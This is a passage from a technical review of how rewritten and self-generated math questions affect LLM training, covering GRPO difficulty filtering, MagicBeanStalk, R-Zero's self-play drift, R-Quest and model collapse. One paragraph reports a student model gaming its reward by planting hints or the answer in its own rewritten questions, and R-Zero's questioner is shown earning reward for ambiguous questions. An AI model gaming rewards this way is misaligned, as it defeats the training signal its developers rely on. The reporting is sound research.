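MathAgent's lead over LIMO fell from 3.8 points to 2.2, so a little over 40% of the original lead came from the solutions and the rest from the questions. Even the randomly chosen NuminaMath questions raised the score by 2.9 points, and replacing them with MathAgent's questions added another 4.3.

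The MathAgent paper also tests a form of training that uses no teacher solutions. The student attempts each question itself and learns to prefer its better attempts to its worse ones. Starting from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that scored 47.4, training on 32,000 questions gave 47.9 with NuminaMath, 48.0 with Magpie and 49.1 with MathAgent. The three sets of questions ranked in the same order as before, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores was only 1.2 points.

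MathAgent's questions scored as more varied than Magpie's, but a model also rated them as harder, and four doctoral researchers who did not know the source of each question rated them higher for quality (4.2 out of 5, against 3.5 for Magpie's). Any of these differences could explain the result. The solutions may also have differed in quality, since the team did not filter them and the solving model may have made more mistakes on some question sets than on others.

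A much larger study varied the questions and the teacher separately. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on building training data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 31,600 examples in each dataset. They first took questions from 21 math sources and had one teacher, DeepSeek-R1, answer them all. Training on the best source, the synthetic questions from OpenMathInstruct-2, gave an average of 58.8% on three math tests, just ahead of the human-written problems in NuminaMath at 58.5%. The lowest-ranked source gave 38.6%. Some of the gap between the best and lowest-ranked sources may come from having more distinct questions, because the team repeated questions from sources that were too small.

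A later experiment used the same questions but changed the teacher, the model that writes the solutions. The math average was 71.6% with solutions from QwQ-32B, 64.8% with DeepSeek-R1 and 49.0% with a Phi-4 model. Changing the teacher moved the average by about 23 points, compared with about 20 for changing the questions. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 even though it was weaker at solving problems itself.

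Mixing question sources did not help. With the size of the training set fixed, training on the best two sources of coding questions gave an average score of 41.3% across all the team's tests, while training on the best 16 gave 36.4%. The team found the same pattern for math and used OpenMathInstruct-2 as its only source of math questions. Adding sources increases variety but also brings in poorer questions, and in these experiments the poorer questions lowered scores more than the variety raised them.

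Guha and colleagues also varied the number of solutions per question while keeping the dataset size fixed. For math, four solutions per question worked best and 16 came second. At 16 solutions each, 31,600 examples contain only about 2,000 different questions. Two thousand distinct questions from a good source are still far more varied than hundreds of rewrites of seven problems, so this result need not conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding.

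The best balance between the number of questions and the number of solutions per question probably depends on the size of the dataset. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) fixed the training set at 300 examples. Accuracy on the hardest MATH questions peaked at three varied solutions per question, then fell as more solutions displaced questions. When the student model could make several attempts at each problem, choosing varied questions helped more than choosing varied solutions, and choosing both gave the best results.

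## Rewritten problems in reinforcement learning: matching difficulty to the model

In reinforcement learning, a student model learns only from questions it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so it may learn nothing from even a varied set of sound questions. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because the student always has a worked solution to copy.

### Problems the student solves only sometimes

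Most of the studies here use an algorithm called GRPO. The student makes a group of N attempts at each question, and attempt i earns a reward r<sub>i</sub> of 1 or 0. The success rate is the share of attempts that were correct:

p = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> r<sub>i</sub>

Each attempt then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the success rate:

A<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> − p

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size.

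Suppose the student makes 8 attempts at the beef problem and reaches the correct answer, $110, in 3 of them. The success rate is 3/8 = 0.375, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 and each wrong one has an advantage of 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. If all 8 attempts are correct, the success rate is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0, and if all 8 are wrong, the success rate is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0.

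Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, shows that the average squared advantage in a group is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when half the attempts succeed, 0.234 for 3 out of 8, and 0.109 for 1 or 7 out of 8. The same factor sets the size of the training step. If g<sub>+</sub> is the average direction in which the correct attempts push the parameters, and g<sub>−</sub> is the average for the wrong ones, then

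(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> A<sub>i</sub> g<sub>i</sub> = p(1 − p)(g<sub>+</sub> − g<sub>−</sub>)

Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by their standard deviation, which changes the factor to √(p(1 − p)). This curve is flatter, but it still peaks at p = 1/2 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

Eight attempts are a small sample, so a student that solves a question 90% of the time will still get all eight right in about 43% of groups (0.9<sup>8</sup>), and the question will then look useless. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a common remedy, dynamic sampling, which throws out groups that are all right or all wrong and keeps drawing questions until the batch is full of mixed groups. With dynamic sampling, the student reaches the same accuracy sooner.

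A model needs mixed results on a problem to learn from it, but they don't guarantee that it will. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three small models and followed the problems that each solved less than 10% of the time at the start. Between 17% and 30% of these were still below 10% at the end, even though some attempts had earned a reward. Guaranteeing one correct attempt in every group of eight didn't help. The correct answers to these problems often came from incoherent reasoning, and they pushed the parameters in directions that had little in common with those from the rest of the training set. Data augmentation didn't fix this either.

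### A pool of 78,000 problems

*MagicBeanStalk* pooled about 78,000 openly available math problems to measure how much of an ordinary training set is useful in this sense. gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, tried each problem eight times. It had mixed results on only 12.2% of them, failed every attempt on 6.3%, and solved the rest every time, so about 88% of the pool gave no signal.

Training on the whole pool raised the model's average on eight math tests from 61.2% to 62.3%. Training only on problems with mixed results, and with at least one correct solution that finished within the length limit, raised it to 67.0%.

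Whether a problem is useful depends on the model and on how much the model may write. The team compared GPT-5-nano with gpt-oss-120b on 15,470 of the harder problems. Switching models moved 32.3% of the problems into a different class (always solved, sometimes solved or never solved). When the team raised gpt-oss-120b's limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the share it never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6%.

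Selecting problems with mixed results discards the hardest ones, which may show what the student still has to learn. The team tested this on 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times out of eight without running out of space. For each one, a stronger model wrote and solved one easier problem that needed some of the same reasoning. Given that example, gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) applies a similar idea to training. Rewriting hard problems into simpler variants made up to 18.9% of them solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods.

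### Rewriting the hard problems directly

The simplest approach is to ask a teacher model for new versions of the hard problems. *MagicBeanStalk* gave a teacher each seed with a verified solution and asked for new problems that tested the same skills and were "not a simple rewrite". It kept only the problems that gpt-oss-120b solved in one to seven of eight attempts.

They then compared three training sets of about the same size, all made from the same 2,195 seeds, which included problems the model never solved and problems it solved only some of the time. They trained the model for one pass through each set and averaged its scores on two years of the AIME and two rounds of HMMT, a contest run by Harvard and MIT students.

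| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seeds | 65.3 |
| Direct rewrites | 63.9 |
| MagicBeanStalk's own method | 69.2 |

The untrained model averages about 56% on these four contests in the team's main results, so training on the direct rewrites added roughly eight points. Training on the seeds, which a developer already has, added slightly more. In a longer comparison on all eight tests, the model scored 66.8% after training on the direct rewrites and 67.0% after training on the best existing problems.

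The team found two reasons for this. The first is that most rewrites were shallow. GPT-5.6 rated 300 of them on how well they kept the seed problem's reasoning and how new they were. Only 3.0% scored at least 4 out of 5 on both, compared with 19.7% of the problems from the team's own method.

The second weakness of direct rewriting is that it gave too few usable problems. From about 1,250 seeds that gpt-oss-120b had failed on every attempt, it produced 2,494 candidates, of which 31.7% had the right difficulty and a correct solution within the length limit. That is about 0.6 usable problems per seed, and more than half the seeds had none. Asking the teacher for more rewrites solves only part of this. When the team let direct rewriting use as much compute as their own method on 64 seeds, it found a problem of suitable difficulty for 56 of them, up from 32, but a reasonably new one for only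 29.

### Splitting a problem and recombining the parts

The team's own method takes a hard problem apart and builds a new one from similar parts:

1. Several strong models try the seed until one reaches the known answer, and the system keeps that solution.
2. A teacher writes two or three easier problems that together cover the skills in the solution. Weaker models then try the seed with these solved problems as examples. The system keeps the split only if at least one of them does better than before.
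3. The system splits each easier problem in the same way, up to three levels deep.
4. The teacher writes harder variants of the smallest problems and drops any that the weakest model solves more than 80% of the time.
5. The teacher joins the new small problems into a larger one, using the way the original parts fitted together as its pattern, and repeats this until it has a new version of the whole seed.
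6. The student tries the result eight times. The system keeps it if between one and seven attempts succeed and at least one correct solution fits the length limit.

The beef problem is far too easy for this, but it shows the idea. It splits into finding the total weight of the packs and finding the cost of a given weight. A harder variant of the first part has 5 packs of 4 pounds and 3 packs of 2 pounds, which weigh 26 pounds in total. In a harder variant of the second, beef costs $6 a pound for the first 10 pounds and $5 a pound after that. The combined problem is to find what James pays for all eight packs, which is $60 + $80 = $140. The reasoning still goes from packs to weight to cost, but the seed's arithmetic no longer solves the problem.

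The method produced a usable problem for 74.7% of the 1,250 hard seeds, compared with 43.8% for direct rewriting. Training on its problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average on the eight tests from 61.2% to 69.8%.

That gain is for answers of up to 16,000 tokens, the limit used in training. At 32,000 tokens, the trained model scored 77.4% and the untrained one 75.9%, so much of the improvement probably comes from learning to finish sooner. The models trained on existing problems or direct rewrites did no better than the untrained model at this length. But on 47 especially hard contest problems, the new method still led, by 27.1% to 16.2%.

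The stored answers may also be wrong. When three strong models checked 150 of the new problems, a majority confirmed the stored answer for 80.0% of them and all three rejected it for 8.0%, although the checkers may fail on hard problems. The final filter removes wrong answers that the student never reaches, but not those that match a common mistake.

Reinforcement learning on programming problems shows a similar pattern. *Combinatorial Synthesis* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B did 5.7% and 6.8% worse when trained on two earlier synthetic datasets than when trained on TACO, a collection of existing problems. A method that breaks problems into elements and recombines them did better. On one coding test, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 25.4% with this method, 22.8% with the best earlier synthetic data and 22.6% with existing problems.

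### Rewriting from the student's own solutions

Other teams have had more success with rewriting. *Beyond Pass@1* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes variational problem synthesis, in which the student rewrites problems itself during training. The system finds seed problems that the student solves occasionally, shows the student one of its own correct solutions, and has it write new problems with the same answer. A solution to the beef problem contains the 5 packs, the 20 pounds and the price, so the student might write about a butcher who ships 20 pounds of beef in 5 equal packs at $5.50 a pound. The bill is still $110, so no teacher has to work out a new answer.

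At first the team rewarded the student for any rewrite on which it could reach the seed's answer. The student learned to put hints, or even the answer itself, in the question. The team then rewarded only rewrites that the student solved at a moderate rate, which rules out questions that give away the answer and questions whose answer no longer matches the seed's.

The team compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 12,000 MATH problems. Average accuracy across several math tests rose from 54.8% to 57.7% for a 3-billion-parameter student, from 49.4% to 51.8% for an 8-billion-parameter student, and from 54.8% to 57.3% for a 32-billion-parameter student.

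They also checked whether the gain came only from more training. On six hard tests, the 32-billion-parameter student averaged 22.5% with ordinary training on a harder set of 17,000 problems, 24.6% when that training ran long enough to match the amount of data, and 27.9% with rewrites. But the team chose which version of each model to report by its scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, two of the six tests. On the other four, rewriting beat the longer run by only 0.8 points.

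The harder set also caused a form of drift. All its answers are whole numbers, and the rewrites kept those answers. The student trained with rewrites scored 75.6% on MATH-500, where answers take many forms, compared with 87.0% after ordinary training. Adding 8,000 problems with other kinds of answers raised the score to 88.6%.

### Changing the structure of a problem

In *Question Begets Question*, the seeds come from 1,005 AIME problems set between 1983 and 2024. The student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 5.6% of the 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 contests before training. The teacher, GPT-5-mini, has five operators for changing a problem while keeping its central technique. The team illustrates them with simple problems:

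| Operator | Seed | Rewrite | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalise, then specialise | Count the zeros at the end of 100! in base 10 | The same in base 12 | 24, 48 |
| Vary a parameter and add up | Count the ordered ways to write 20 as a sum of 4 positive integers | Add up the counts for 1, 2 and 3 integers | 969, 191 |
| Ask for another quantity | Find the area of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15 | Find the radius of its inscribed circle | 84, 4 |
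| Invert the problem | Count the positive integer solutions of 20m + 12n = 2012 | Find the smallest total that has exactly 5 solutions | 34, 272 |
| Add a layer | Find the last two digits of 7<sup>2024</sup> | Find the last two digits of 7<sup>2024</sup> + 3<sup>2024</sup> | 01, 82 |

For each seed problem, the teacher picks the three operators that fit best and writes one new problem with each. It may not simply change the numbers, and the new answer must differ from the seed's, whereas MetaMath's filter for paraphrases requires the answer to stay the same. The student then tries each new problem 16 times, and the system favours those the student solves closest to 8 times.

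The team repeated this for 20 rounds of 300 problems. The table shows accuracy on the 60 test problems.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 5.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions | 9.48 |
| Then reinforcement learning on the 1,005 originals | 11.53 |
| Then 5,000 problems from a plain request for similar ones | 12.05 |
| 6,000 problems from the operators, shuffled | 14.44 |
| The same 6,000 problems, in the order of the rounds | 16.46 |

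The plain request for similar problems added almost nothing, although it used nearly as many training steps as the operators. MagicBeanStalk's direct rewrites had a similar result. However, the test has only 60 problems, and the best result beats the originals by about three. Each score also comes from a single trained model, so the team's error margins of about half a point don't include variation between training runs.

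The best seeds were those the student solved 8 to 15 times out of 16. Starting from seeds solved 1 to 7 times gave a final score of 11.35%, no better than training on the originals. Liang and colleagues' method, by contrast, worked better with seeds the student rarely solved than with easier ones. This is probably because their rewrites keep the seed's content and so stay about as hard, while an operator often adds a step, which turns a slightly too easy seed into a problem of about the right difficulty.

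### Joining separate problems

In *HERMES*, Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B to hand parts of a problem to fresh copies of itself, and used rewriting for the narrower purpose of creating training problems where this would be useful. One type joins two or three unrelated seed problems and asks for the sum of their answers, keeping only the last three digits. Joining the beef problem to the cookie problem from GSM8K gives 110 + 6 = 116. Another type uses the answer to one seed to decide which seed to solve next. A program computes the new answer from the known ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 rewords the combined problem and checks that it can still solve the new version.

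Joining problems that are too easy can also bring them to a useful difficulty. If a student solves each of three questions 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it solves all three together about 51% of the time, which is near the rate at which the training signal is strongest. Joining questions that the student always solves doesn't help, because it will always solve the combination too.

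The measured benefit was small. The student scored 46.3% on 238 contest problems after training on 5,239 original problems, and 47.3% when the team added 500 problems made in these ways. Adding 500 plain rephrasings instead gave 45.6%. Scores varied by one to two points across repeated runs, so none of these differences is reliable.

### Why results differ

The table compares training on seeds with training that uses rewrites. The scores come from different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

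| Study | Student | Seeds | Kind of rewrite | Seeds only | With rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MagicBeanStalk*, direct rewrites | gpt-oss-120b | Never or sometimes solved | New problem with the same skills | 65.3 | 63.9 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Occasionally solved | New wording, same answer | 54.8 | 57.3 |
| *Question Begets Question* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Usually solved | Five structural operators | 11.53 | 16.46 |
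| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | General math problems | Mostly joined problems | 46.3 | 47.3 |

Filtering for difficulty can't explain why MagicBeanStalk's direct rewrites failed, because they went through the same kind of filter as the successful ones. Instructions that force a change in structure seem to matter more. An open request for problems that use the same skills gave little or no gain in two studies, and the operators and the recombined parts both beat it. Symbolic rewriting, which edits a program instead of the text, also changes a problem's steps, and it helped a small student model.

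Liang and colleagues' rewrites are the exception, since they helped despite being shallow by MagicBeanStalk's standard. One difference is that they were added to the seeds, while MagicBeanStalk's direct rewrites replaced the seeds. Training length also differed. Liang and colleagues argue that a student that trains repeatedly on the same questions starts to repeat memorised solutions, and that new wording prevents this. MagicBeanStalk's comparison made one pass through the data, which leaves little time for memorising.

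The strength of the student probably matters too. GPT-5-mini is far ahead of a 7-billion-parameter model that solves one AIME problem in eighteen, so it can easily write correct problems that are new to that student. Writing them for gpt-oss-120b is much harder. On the 98 hard problems that gpt-oss-120b always failed, the best single teacher solved only 59 with one attempt at each. MagicBeanStalk didn't test direct rewriting on a small student, so it's unclear how much of the failure is due to the method and how much to the strength of the model.

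## Drift when models train on their own questions round after round

A teacher model that rewrites seed problems usually stays fixed. But a model can also write its own questions, train on them, and then write the next batch with its updated parameters. A fault in one batch then affects the model that writes and answers the next, so drift accumulates. The questions become less varied, and more of them are invalid or have wrong pseudo-labels.

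The best-studied loops start with no seed problems, so their questions are not rewrites. They are still relevant to rewriting because they show what can go wrong when nothing ties the questions to human-written problems and answers.

### R-Zero's questioner and solver

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made two copies of one base model. One copy, the questioner, learns to write hard math questions. The other, the solver, learns to answer them. Each round has three steps:

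1. The questioner trains while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new question 10 times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If s is the share of attempts that agree with the pseudo-label, the questioner earns 1 − 2|s − ½|, less a penalty if the question resembles many others in its batch.
2. The questioner writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one 10 times. The system keeps a question only if between 3 and 7 of the answers match the pseudo-label.
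3. The solver trains on the questions that remain, using GRPO, and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the pseudo-label.

If the solver answers 110 to the beef problem in 5 of 10 attempts, the questioner earns the full reward of 1. The reward falls to 0.2 if the solver answers 110 nine times, and to 0 if it does so every time. This resembles the usual preference in reinforcement learning for questions that a student solves about half the time, but the reward depends on how often the solver's answers agree, not on whether they are correct. Nobody knows the right answer to a new question, so the system cannot tell a hard question from an unclear one.

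The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven math tests rose by 6.49 points over three rounds of training on its own questions, without any outside problems or answers, and then began to fall. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern at every model size they tried, and smaller models declined sooner. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round.

The team expected the filter in step 2 to protect quality as well as set the difficulty. They argue that when almost none of the solver's answers agree, the question is often ambiguous or has no proper answer. Removing the filter lowered the average math score from 49.07 to 47.35. But that experiment measured the whole filter's effect on the student, so it could not show whether the questions that passed were sound.

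### Why the filter favours faulty questions

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero and asked GPT-5.6-Sol, a far stronger model, whether each was valid. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. With 200 questions per round, each share has a margin of error of about seven points, so the fall is much too large to be chance.

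Among the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, only 27.64% were valid. The filter had made the mixture worse. To see by how much, let a be the chance that the filter keeps a valid question and b the chance that it keeps an invalid one. Filtering multiplies the ratio of valid to invalid questions by a/b, so

a/b = (0.2764 ÷ 0.7236) ÷ (0.395 ÷ 0.605) ≈ 0.382 ÷ 0.653 ≈ 0.585

A valid question was therefore about 0.585 times as likely to survive as an invalid one. If the team applied the filter to the same 200 questions, the only counts that fit the percentages are 34 of the 79 valid questions kept (43%) and 89 of the 121 invalid ones (74%).

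A faulty question splits the solver's answers. For example, one version of the beef problem says only that "beef costs $5.50". If the solver reads this as a price per pound in half its attempts and a price per pack in the other half, it answers 110 five times and 27.50 five times. The question passes the filter and earns the questioner the highest possible reward. The filter drops the clear version as too easy, because the solver answers it correctly every time. Contradictory conditions have a similar effect, since different attempts will ignore different conditions. The lower limit probably does remove some bad questions, as Huang and colleagues say, but the upper limit removes a great many good ones.

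The questioner thus learns that faulty questions earn rewards, and the solver is not trained to reject them. Li and colleagues later collected 1,317 invalid questions from the solver's training sets across the five rounds. Of these, 28.9% were contradictory, 27.5% had no solution, 23.9% were ambiguous, and 13.7% were missing information.

To test whether invalid questions harm the solver, the team built two training sets of 1,273 questions that shared 766 valid ones. The remaining 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the repaired versions, with instructions to keep the subject and change the difficulty as little as possible. Early in training, Qwen3-4B-Base did about equally well with either set. By the end, it averaged 46.54 with the invalid questions and 49.91 with the repaired ones. The untrained model scored 46.17 in the team's tests, so training on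 the set with invalid questions produced almost no gain. Repaired questions have definite answers as well as clearer wording, and the experiment doesn't separate the two benefits.

### The same exercise in new words

R-Zero's repetition penalty uses BLEU, a score of how many short runs of words two texts share. The system groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward of every question in it. The penalty works only if questions of the same kind land in the same group.

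BLEU often put questions of the same type into different groups. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol sort 200 filtered questions from the fifth round by what they asked and how the problem was set up. Three types made up 59.5% of the sample. BLEU had split the largest type into 22 groups because the questions used different wording, notation or numbers. Suppose one exercise makes up 22% of a batch. If all the copies were in one group, each would lose 0.22 from a reward of at most 1. If they were spread evenly over 22 groups, each would lose only 0.01, which would hardly discourage the questioner from writing more.

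In another set of samples, the five largest question types made up 17.0% of the questions in the first round and 69.0% in the fifth.

A simple measure of wording can hide drift. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, scored R-Zero's questions by the variety of their word pairs. The score dropped from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then recovered as the questions became much longer. Longer text naturally contains more distinct word pairs, so the team attributes the recovery to length. They also think the questions became harder mainly because they were wordier.

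### R-Quest's checks for validity and novelty

Li and colleagues built R-Quest, a new version of the loop that checks each question for validity and novelty before the questioner can earn a positive reward.

The validity check needs a solver that can recognise invalid questions. The team took 2,240 questions from R-Zero's training sets, which GPT-5.6-Sol had labelled as valid or invalid, with a reference answer for each valid one. Before the loop began, they briefly trained the base model on most of these questions to solve the valid ones and write INVALID for the rest. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer or a correct rejection and lost half a point for rejecting a valid question, so it could not do well by rejecting everything.

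During the loop, the solver checks each new question for validity nine times. If more than half of the verdicts are INVALID, the questioner receives a negative reward. Otherwise the solver answers the question ten times, and the questioner's reward depends on how much those answers disagree, similar to the reward in R-Zero.

For the novelty check, a frozen copy of the base model compares the question with K others, drawn at random from the same batch. It judges whether each pair is really the same exercise, whatever the wording and numbers. A single match reduces the reward to zero. If p is the share of the batch that belongs to the same type, the chance of passing is approximately

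P(pass) ≈ (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>

The team used K = 8, so a question whose type makes up 10% of the batch passes about 43% of the time (0.9<sup>8</sup>), and one whose type makes up 30% passes about 6% of the time (0.7<sup>8</sup>). Common types are therefore removed much more often than rare ones. Random sampling also takes far fewer judgments than comparing every pair, which would take about two million for a starting batch of 2,048 questions.

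With a stricter check (K = 16 instead of K = 8), the five largest types made up 16.8% of the fourth round's questions, down from 30.0%, but the solver's math scores were lower throughout. Li and colleagues suspect that the stricter check also blocked harder versions of familiar exercises.

Over ten rounds, the two systems moved far apart:

| System | Before training | Best score | After ten rounds | Change after ten rounds |
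|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 46.17 | 49.10 (round 3) | 34.60 | −11.57 |
| R-Quest | 46.17 | 51.92 (round 10) | 51.92 | +5.75 |

R-Quest's lead over R-Zero is much smaller if a developer stops R-Zero at its peak. Over the first five rounds, R-Quest's best score was 51.64, about two and a half points above R-Zero's. Two earlier methods that only discourage repetition, OCNR and R-Diverse, reached 49.57 and 49.82, less than a point above R-Zero. Tests that removed parts of R-Quest suggest that validity matters more than novelty in the long run. The solver collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but declined only slightly without the novelty check and stayed above the untrained model.

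R-Quest's validity check is often wrong. On 297 held-out questions, the tenth-round solver rejected 86.36% of the invalid ones, but its accuracy averaged across valid and invalid questions was only 72.93%, so it must have accepted only about 59.5% of the valid ones. Rejecting valid questions does little harm in the loop, because the questioner can always write more, and between 94.5% and 97.5% of its questions were valid from the fourth round on. Those percentages come from GPT-5.6-Sol, the same model that taught the solver what counts as valid, so unlike the test scores, they partly measure how well the solver learned that model's standards.

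R-Quest also takes 10% of the solver's training data in every round from the original labelled questions. Some of its stability may come from this fixed supply of checked questions.

### Majority votes that get worse

A valid question can still do harm if its stored answer is wrong, and the harm can build up over repeated rounds. If the solver makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the majority vote selects the wrong answer. Training then rewards that answer, and the solver makes the mistake more often in the next round.

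VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's votes, judged against a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third, and that Huang acknowledged this as a fundamental problem for such systems. Li and colleagues found that by the tenth round, R-Zero's majority answer was right on only 2.06% of its valid questions, compared with 54.69% for R-Quest. Missing answers and answers that the checking model could not settle did not count as right. The solver had largely lost the ability to answer even valid questions, so bad questions alone can't explain why R-Zero's scores continued to fall. Its share of valid questions had recovered from 39.5% in the fifth round to 49.0% by the tenth.

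*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the same decline in Qwen3-8B-Base, trained in a loop with no guidance beyond the usual difficulty filter. The team checked the model's majority answers to 200 questions in each round against human-verified reference answers. Accuracy fell from 83% after the first round to 65% after the fifth.

Their own system, DiagEvo, makes two changes. First, an outside model compares the solver's failed attempts with successful ones, records the cause of each error, and steers the questioner towards recurring causes. For example, if the solver often forgets to check whether a solution is allowed, later questions will test that. Second, the winning answer must have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. Five votes for 110 and four for 27.50 would fail this test. The rule therefore removes many of the split votes that R-Zero's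 filter lets through.

On the same fifth-round questions, a solver trained with the record of errors was right 72% of the time, and one trained with both changes was right 75% of the time. The differences therefore come from the solvers' training, not the difficulty of the questions. DiagEvo delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Its average score on five math tests reached 72.3% in the fifth round, then slipped to 71.4% by the seventh. The unguided loop peaked at 69.5% in the third round and fell to 68.0%.

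*AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a check on the solver's two most common answers, say 110 and 27.50. It tells the model that the solution ending in 110 is probably wrong and has it solve the problem again, then does the same with the solution ending in 27.50. If both new solutions reach the same answer, that answer becomes the pseudo-label. If they disagree, the solver doesn't train on the question.

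With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of majority votes fell from 70.00% to 35.06% over five rounds, while that of AERO's check fell from 72.27% to 50.91%. Both were measured against answers from another model, DeepSeek-R1, rather than verified answers, and AERO's check gets some of its advantage by dropping the questions it cannot settle. The student still improved on tests of math, physics and general reasoning, from an average of 45.7 to 48.5, even though about half the labels were wrong by the last round. The earlier experiments with noisy answers make this less surprising, since Qwen models learned something there from data with many wrong labels.

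Gao and colleagues blame the falling label accuracy on harder questions. That is plausible, since the questioner is meant to find questions at the edge of the solver's ability. The drop therefore does not prove that the solver is getting worse. Testing that requires using the same questions in every round.

### Labels that improve on a fixed pool

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests its method, EasyRL, starting with 20,000 problems from an existing collection. The model trained on 2,000 of the easier problems with their answers. The other 18,000 were harder, and the team hid their answers.

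After this first training, the model solves each hidden-answer problem twice. If the answers agree, that answer becomes the pseudo-label. If they differ, the model reviews both and either chooses one or solves the problem again. The system leaves the most uncertain problems for a later round. The model then trains on the new pseudo-labels together with the 2,000 known answers, and the process repeats.

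Repeated training on a model's own answers can improve those answers when the questions come from people and don't change. Over three rounds, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's labels across the whole pool rose from 41.06% to 46.46%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 31.86% to 38.29%, and a small Llama model from 17.70% to 25.28%.

The labels that the system added in later rounds, however, were much less accurate, when it was choosing from problems that earlier rounds had put off. Of the 7B model's newly selected labels, 29.49% were right in the second round and only 14.12%, or about 149 of 1,055, in the third. The 1.5B model's average test score also stopped improving after the third round. It was 40.3% in that round, 40.4% in the fourth and 39.5% in the fifth. Yu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that errors in the pseudo-labels had accumulated.

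The systems in the table used different questions and checks, so only the direction within each row is meaningful.

| Labels | First measurement | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, majority vote | 79% (round 1) | 63% (round 3) |
| Wei and colleagues' unguided loop, majority vote | 83% (round 1) | 65% (round 5) |
| AERO's loop, majority vote | 70.00% (round 1) | 35.06% (round 5) |
| AERO's loop, its own check | 72.27% (round 1) | 50.91% (round 5) |
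| EasyRL 7B, whole fixed pool | 41.06% (round 1) | 46.46% (round 3) |
| EasyRL 7B, newly selected problems | 29.49% (round 2) | 14.12% (round 3) |

### How far the theory of model collapse applies

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that generative models degrade when each one trains on text or images from the one before, an effect called model collapse. *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* (Borji, 2024) describes it as a feedback loop in which errors compound. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), the rarest kinds of content in the original distribution disappear first.

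Rare topics can disappear when each new model learns only from questions the last model wrote. Suppose one question in a thousand is about an unusual topic, and each model writes 1,000 questions for the next. The chance that a batch has no questions on that topic is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no examples of the topic to learn from, and the topic is unlikely to return. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives the same basic cause for model collapse, a gradual loss of information about the real data.

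The main reply is that collapse happens because each generation's synthetic data replaces the data before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, reports that models avoid collapse when synthetic data accumulates alongside the original data. Adding fresh real data in every round also helps. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model that avoids collapse can still end up worse than one trained on the real data alone if it accumulates too much synthetic data.

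R-Zero's decline resembles model collapse, especially in its shrinking range of question types, but the mechanism is different. In the theory of model collapse, a model trains on its own output without selecting from it, and loses information through sampling and small errors. R-Zero selects heavily, and its reward and filter both favour questions that split the solver's answers. This pushes the loop towards ambiguous and contradictory questions much faster than training on unselected output would. Filtering does not protect a loop if the filter relies only on the model's agreement with itself.

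The remedy from the theory, keeping some human data in training, does seem to work here too. Yu, Liang and colleagues changed R-Zero so that the questioner sees up to five human-written examples before it writes a question, and the solver trains on some human examples too. The examples came from a random 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions. The length and variety of the new questions then stayed steady. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 53.7% on nine tests with R-Zero, 55.1% with the 1% sample and 56.7% with the 5% sample. A model trained on the whole collection scored 56.0%. EasyRL likewise keeps its 2,000 known answers in every round, and it did not collapse as R-Zero did, though nobody ran it for ten rounds.

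Most rewriting is safer than these loops because it starts from human-written seed questions, and in many methods the teacher never trains on its own questions. An answer-matching filter also works differently from R-Zero's when the expected answer comes from the seed. In Liang and colleagues' variational problem synthesis, for example, the stored answer is always the seed's, so a common mistake can't become the new answer by majority vote. The risk of drift returns when a method changes the answer and takes the new one from the student, or when it uses rewrites as seeds for more rewrites. Variety can still shrink even when every answer is right, because a filter can't restore a kind of question that the rewriting model has stopped producing.

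## When a rewritten question counts as a leaked test question

A rewritten question can be clear, correct and new to the dataset but still be too close to a question on the test later used to grade the student. A test question copied word for word into the training data is clearly contamination, but it is harder to decide when a rewritten question counts.

### From exact copies to ordinary practice

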